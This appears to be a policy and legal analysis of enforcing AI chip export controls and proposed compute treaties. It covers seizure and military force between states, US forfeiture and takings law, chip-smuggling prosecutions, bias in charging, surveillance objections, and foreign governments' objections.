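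Critics of AI arms control doubt that China would honour an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to block enforcement. They expect AI regulation to hold back the United States more than China.

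China's trade record is a good reason not to rely on its promises, and both plans already assume that each side will try to cheat. So the record matters less than whether American inspectors could quickly get into a suspicious building in China, and what the United States could do if China kept them out.

### Seizure and force between states

If a country refuses to comply, Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. The coalition would also stop supplying the country with chips and the equipment to make them. If these measures failed, their draft treaty would allow "protective actions", which could include seizing chip clusters and, as a last resort, using military force.

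Military force would rarely recover chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s weighs roughly 160 tonnes, at about 130 kilograms per eight-chip server, not counting racks and cooling. Soldiers couldn't carry that out of a hostile country quickly, so they would be more likely to destroy the servers or cut off the power. A coalition could realistically seize chips in transit, on a ship or at a friendly port, or collect them after the other government had agreed to give them up.

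The legal basis for an attack would also be weak. The UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A hidden data centre isn't an armed attack, and the United States and China can each veto that approval. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Members of a chip treaty could agree in advance to inspections and seizures, but their agreement wouldn't bind countries that never joined.

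Military threats would be most credible against weaker countries. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. For this situation, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate AI, beginning with covert cyberattacks.

Plan A would build a similar threat into the agreement through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would put its newest computers where the other could reach them, so either could destroy the other's computing capacity if it was willing to lose its own. A government caught with a secret cluster would risk losing far more chips than it had hidden.

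The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling a dispute before it reaches that point. At one point in the scenario, American regulators want to ban a new Chinese training method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critic doubts that either government would expose so much of its economy to a rival on those terms. One of the scenario's creators replied that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present, and that the group would welcome a better one.

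This kind of deterrence is harder to apply to chips because no instrument can warn of dangerous AI development as clearly as radar can show a nuclear missile launch. If inspectors found 2,000 undeclared H100s in a Chinese warehouse, American officials would have to decide whether the chips belonged to a smuggler or to a secret government project. Destroying China's data centres over a smuggler's stock would be absurd, and ruling out a government project might take months.

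## When is it legitimate to take chips from their holders?

Some holders of diverted chips bought them honestly, and most owners covered by a treaty would have bought theirs legally. American courts have already decided when the government may take cars, yachts, raisins and gun parts from such owners. Those rulings are a reasonable guide to how judges would treat chips.

### Buyers in good faith

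Unlike a stolen chip, a smuggled chip was first sold by its owner, who was paid for it. Under the commercial code that almost every American state has adopted, even someone who got goods by lying to the seller can pass good title to an honest buyer. So a cloud company that unknowingly buys a server from a front company usually owns it.

The Constitution gives little protection to an owner who didn't know their property was being used illegally. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let the state keep a car in which a man had met a prostitute, although his wife owned half of it and knew nothing about the meeting. In 2000, Congress created a general defence for innocent owners, but it doesn't apply to forfeitures under some laws, including the 1917 law on illegal exports.

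Owners have a right to notice and a hearing, but not always before the seizure. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed officers to seize a yacht before its owner had a hearing, because the yacht could sail away. In 1993 it required a hearing before the government seized a house. A server in a warehouse awaiting export could be moved before a hearing, as the yacht could. That is less likely once an established company has installed the server in a rack, so a court order not to move it might be enough until a judge had heard the owner.

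Delay after a seizure is expensive for a chip owner. An eight-chip server rented out at $2 an hour per chip brings in about $140,000 a year before costs. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), two women had waited more than a year to recover cars that police seized over other people's drug offences. The Supreme Court held that owners have a right to a timely forfeiture hearing, but not to an earlier hearing on whether they can have the property back while they wait. Federal law sometimes lets a judge release property early if the seizure would stop a business from operating.

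Two of the justices in the majority questioned whether modern civil forfeiture is fair. Critics object that agencies can take property without a conviction and then benefit from the proceeds. In 2017 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 100 cash seizures by the Drug Enforcement Administration, and for only 44 of them could the agency show that the seizure had helped or been connected to a criminal investigation. AI servers are valuable and easy to resell, so agencies could be tempted to seize them for the proceeds too. Requiring a conviction before forfeiture would remove much of that temptation, but would also let smugglers who had fled abroad keep a claim to their stock.

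Forfeiture can also be too harsh for the offence. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country without reporting $357,144 in cash that he was otherwise free to take. The Supreme Court ruled that confiscating all of it would be an unconstitutional fine, because his only crime was failing to report it. A university that forgot to declare 64 H100s worth $1.9 million could make a similar argument.

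BIS could also make diverted chips almost worthless without seizing them, by publishing their serial numbers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions in court, so an owner whose chip was listed by mistake might struggle to get it taken off the list. A fair scheme would need a quick appeal to someone outside the investigation.

### Other people's data

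A data centre may hold the work of hundreds of customers who have nothing to do with a smuggled server. In April 2009, FBI agents investigating a telecoms fraud took the equipment of Core IP Networks, a data centre company in Dallas. Its chief executive said about 50 businesses lost access to their email and records.

The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. A warrant for chips can be unusually precise because it can list their serial numbers. An AI chip's own memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so officers who only want the hardware can take the chips and leave the storage drives. Customers would still lose any unsaved work, so the operator should have time to move them to other machines if there is no sign that it will hide the chips.

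Investigators will often want the drives as well, since they may show who used the chips, but searching them is much more intrusive. In a case about drug tests in baseball, agents had a warrant for the records of ten players and took those of hundreds. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that they had to return the other players' records. Judges could limit a search of the drives to customer accounts and usage logs, and have a separate team remove unrelated files before investigators see anything.

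American officials can carry out routine inspections of a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, without a warrant, but not of data centres. Unless Congress and the courts added data centres to this group, inspectors would generally need the operator's consent or an administrative warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal one.

### When would the government have to pay?

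The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Whether the clause applies depends on what the government does to the chip and why.

| Government action | Example | Is payment likely to be due? |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiting a chip because of a crime | A server seized on its way to China | No |
| Taking a lawfully bought chip | Collecting a university's H100s under a treaty | Yes |
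| Ordering the owner to destroy a lawful chip | A ban on private ownership | Unclear |
| Moving the chip but leaving the owner in possession of the title | A monitored site with access over the internet | Unclear |
| Limiting what the owner may do with it | The November 2026 rule on renting | Usually not |

In *Bennis*, the Court also held that the government doesn't have to pay for property it acquires through lawful forfeiture. But anyone in the United States may own an H100, so a diverted one isn't contraband in the way heroin is, and the government has to connect the particular chip to a crime. A law against undeclared chips wouldn't entirely change that, because the same chip would be legal once its owner declared it.

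Taking lawfully held property, by contrast, usually requires compensation, even when the purpose is good. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay farmers for raisins it wanted to keep off the market. A treaty that made the university in Ohio surrender its 64 chips would probably create the same duty. Compensation is normally the market value and excludes lost profits. If news of the treaty had cut the price of an H100 from $30,000 to $20,000, the owner could argue for the earlier price, because courts usually ignore changes in value that the government's own project causes. If that argument succeeded, the government would owe $1.92 million instead of $1.28 million.

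The closest precedent for a chip ban is the ban on bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. In 2018 the federal government ordered owners to destroy or surrender theirs and paid them nothing. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021, reasoning that the owners had always been subject to the existing ban on machine guns. The Supreme Court later struck down the order for other reasons. Owners of H100s have a stronger claim, because no earlier law gave them reason to expect that the government might prohibit their chips.

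Owners who kept their chips at a monitored site would lose less than owners who gave them up, but inspectors would have continuing access to private property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a rule letting union organisers enter farms was a taking. It made an exception for reasonable inspections required as a condition of a licence, so a treaty's inspections would be easier to defend in court if the treaty licensed data centres on that condition.

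Owners rarely receive compensation for rules that restrict how they use their property. In 1979 the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling old artefacts made with eagle feathers, partly because the owners could still keep and display them. A data centre barred from serving Chinese customers can likewise rent to others, although it may earn less.

### Licensed sales and smuggling

When prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, the US attorney in Houston said, "The country that controls these chips will control AI technology," according to the Justice Department. Hours later, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the two chip models in the case, to approved Chinese customers.

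Imprisoning people for smuggling H200s to China looks inconsistent with allowing sales there for a 25% fee. If the chips are dangerous enough in China to justify years in prison, the government shouldn't allow the sales; otherwise, the defendants seem to have done little worse than avoid a fee that didn't yet exist.

Defence lawyers used the policy change in court, arguing that details of Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove a client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they didn't. Prosecutors said the material was privileged. Hoyt withdrew the demand on 15 June, the day the trial was due to start, and delayed it, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge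 in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports.

The legal reply is strong. Nobody had a licence for these exports in 2024 and 2025, and a later change of policy doesn't make them lawful. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). The company was accused of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, and the Court allowed the prosecution to continue although the president had since lifted the arms embargo. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* points out that the H100, the other model in Gatekeeper, remained barred from China after Trump's announcement.

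Licensed sales also differ from smuggling in practice, because a licensed buyer has to give its name and screen its own customers. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, said in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* that smuggled chips "disappear into unknown end-uses with zero accountability". Greg Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, said in FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling* that the licence and the recipient were what mattered, and that the equipment in his case was going towards possible weapons development.

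These replies support a conviction better than they support a long sentence. The length of a sentence depends partly on the harm done, which is harder to prove if the buyer could now get the same chip legally. Prosecutors would be more convincing if they emphasised the lies and the buyer's identity more than the chip's power. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg that the government was "sending mixed messages" about how much the controls matter.

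The White House denies any inconsistency. In December 2026 a spokesman said the most advanced chips must go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That statement is consistent with the sales, because the H200 is no longer one of Nvidia's most advanced chips and Alibaba isn't a shell company. It is less consistent with prosecutors' description a year earlier of the H100 and H200 as the "building blocks of AI superiority".

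### Who gets charged?

The Justice Department has previously been accused of targeting people of Chinese origin. Its China Initiative, which began in 2018, was meant to stop economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that 88% of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage and that courts had convicted only about a quarter of those charged. The department ended the programme in 2022. The official responsible said that he had found no biased decisions but that the programme had created a harmful impression of bias.

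Some descriptions of the chip cases could encourage the same impression. The Justice Department called two Gatekeeper defendants "PRC natives", although one, Benlin Yuan, is a Canadian citizen. In the Tampa case, the department identified Hon Ning Ho as an American citizen born in Hong Kong, but ABC Audio's *3 Chinese nationals charged with smuggling Nvidia, HP chips to China* (2025) and FOX 13 both counted him as Chinese.

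Punishment can also depend on where a defendant was born. Alan Hao Hsu is a naturalised American citizen, and his plea agreement warned that he could lose his citizenship and be deported, according to CyberScoop. Someone born in the United States who committed the same crime would not face that risk.

None of this shows that investigators choose suspects by ancestry. Brokers who can find buyers in Shenzhen are more likely to speak Chinese and have business ties there, so a fair investigation could produce many Chinese defendants. Prosecutors have also charged Brian Raymond in the Tampa case, and Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in the Georgia one. To test for bias, researchers would need to compare these cases with similar ones that investigators dropped.

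Sellers may discriminate even if officials don't, because turning away every customer with a Chinese name is cheaper than checking each one. Federal law forbids refusing a contract because of someone's race or ancestry. The warning signs in BIS's guidance mostly concern what a customer does, such as ordering chips for a building without enough power, and are fairer and more useful than judging customers by their names.

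A second complaint is that small brokers go to prison while large suppliers keep the profits. The charges in the main American cases name a co-founder of Supermicro, but not Supermicro itself, Nvidia or Lenovo. Lenovo sold chips to Hsu's company, but The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that servers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He said diversion happened further down the supply chain, among companies that "are not my customers". Nvidia has introduced Fleet Intelligence, a system for checking chips' identity and location. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing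 by Huang or Nvidia.

Many in Congress aren't satisfied. After House members questioned Huang for more than 11 hours, a Republican committee chair accused him of "willful blindness" (Curi (2026), *Willful blindness*). In criminal law, willful blindness requires more than carelessness. American officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent (2026), *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Those gaps could support a civil penalty without proof of a crime.

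The Commerce Department's figures suggest that large companies do sometimes pay export penalties. These penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and authorities charged more than 300 individuals and five corporations, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026). Small brokers could hardly have paid most of the $324 million. But the figures cover all kinds of exports, and authorities may still be treating the largest chip suppliers more gently.

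Political connections make that suspicion harder to dispel. Huang told senators that Trump had phoned him twice in November, during Huang's brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive. Vice President Vance had also offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Jeffrey Kessler of helping Nvidia get around the controls, which the Commerce Department disputes. Nobody has shown that these contacts affected a decision to prosecute. Published criteria for charging companies would make such decisions easier to defend.

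### Is chip regulation a surveillance state?

Critics of Plan A called its chip controls "Orwellian" and a "global panopticon", after a prison design in which guards can watch every inmate. Scott Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026) by comparing the plan to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax, an anxiety drug. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules.

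Alexander guesses that Plan A would make the chip industry more burdensome to work in than about 95% of American industries, up from around 50%. He points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chip exporters to check their customers, with little protest. But those rules cover sales to China, so they don't show that Americans would accept registering chips they keep at home.

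He accepts that enforcement can do more damage than the rule itself. His example is cocaine prohibition, which led to DEA raids without warning, street searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. He thinks chips are more like Xanax because a few large companies make them.

The same American law covers pharmacies and drug dealers. Under it, authorities inspect registered pharmacies with an administrative warrant and raid unregistered dealers. Chip owners would be divided in the same way. The comparison with medicine fits Google or a university that has declared its chips, but not a hidden cluster, which is by definition outside the system of registration and inspection.

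Even so, if police only want the hardware from a hidden cluster, they can watch the exits, knock and show a warrant, rather than burst in as they might on a drug dealer. Police may enter without knocking if they reasonably suspect that a warning would be dangerous or let someone destroy evidence. A dealer can flush cocaine down a toilet, but two eight-chip servers weigh about 260 kilograms and are hard to dispose of quickly. Someone could still erase the data in seconds, which matters if officers need to prove what the chips were doing.

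The size of the cluster matters more than the kind of crime. A site with 1,000 H100s is an industrial building. Two servers, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, draw up to about 20 kilowatts and could run in a large house with an upgraded electricity supply. If better algorithms forced the limit down to a single H100, the police would be looking for a card inside a desktop computer, and the comparison with cocaine would fit well.

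Courts have already considered some of the methods such a search would use. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), officers pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana, and the Supreme Court ruled that they needed a warrant. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city's collection of detailed electricity data from homes was also a search, but a reasonable one because the city wasn't using the data to look for crimes. Police searching for chips in homes couldn't rely on that reason.

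Scher and colleagues write that monitoring consumer computers is "certainly not morally desirable", but the research ban they prefer would also involve surveillance. They admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and propose narrow legal authority, public reporting and shared international control as safeguards.

Their main answer is that the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company builds superintelligence and can control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power with little public oversight. This is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon. It also doesn't settle how much evidence a judge should demand before approving a search. And an authoritarian government could use a chip treaty as an excuse to watch its critics, whether or not the treaty worked.

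Other critics are more worried about controls built into the chip. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), hardware that examines users' computations would be a legally required security vulnerability and could push AI work into an underground market. This objection applies to Plan A, which would eventually let either the United States or China stop a chip remotely, but much less to a register of serial numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends excluding consumer hardware as far as possible and regularly reviewing which chips need control. Those limits would help keep enforcement out of people's homes, but they would leave small hidden clusters alone.

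### Why other countries may object

Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian company that lawfully bought its chips in 2024 and never moved them could need an American licence to keep renting them to Chinese customers. The United States argues that buyers accept export conditions when they choose American technology. This is reasonable for a company that signed an agreement with those conditions, but less so for someone who bought the server second-hand, or for conditions that Washington added after the sale.

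European governments rejected a similar claim in 1982. President Reagan tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, even under contracts they had already signed. The European Community replied that goods have no nationality, and that their American origin gave the United States no authority over whoever held them abroad. Britain, France and a Dutch court ordered companies to deliver anyway. Reagan lifted the restrictions within five months.

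China has since shown that it could use the American approach against the United States. In October 2025 it announced that companies would need its permission to ship some foreign-made products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths between other countries. American officials denounced this as an attempt to control global supply chains, and Beijing suspended the rule a month later. A government that accepts American authority over chips in other countries will find it harder to deny China the same authority over products containing Chinese rare earths.

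Some countries also suspect that the controls protect American dominance as much as security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites complaints about "AI protectionism" and notes that countries with few chips have little influence over the rules. The 25% fee on H200 sales strengthens that suspicion. Huang told the Senate that some countries might not accept Nvidia's location technology. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether H20 chips contained a hidden way to track or disable them.

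Washington would have a better case for asking Malaysia to enforce its own permit rules against smugglers than for demanding a server that had never left its declared address. A foreign company with no presence in the United States probably can't use the American Takings Clause to claim payment for such a server. But Malaysia's constitution requires adequate compensation when the state compulsorily acquires property, so the two governments would have to agree on who pays.
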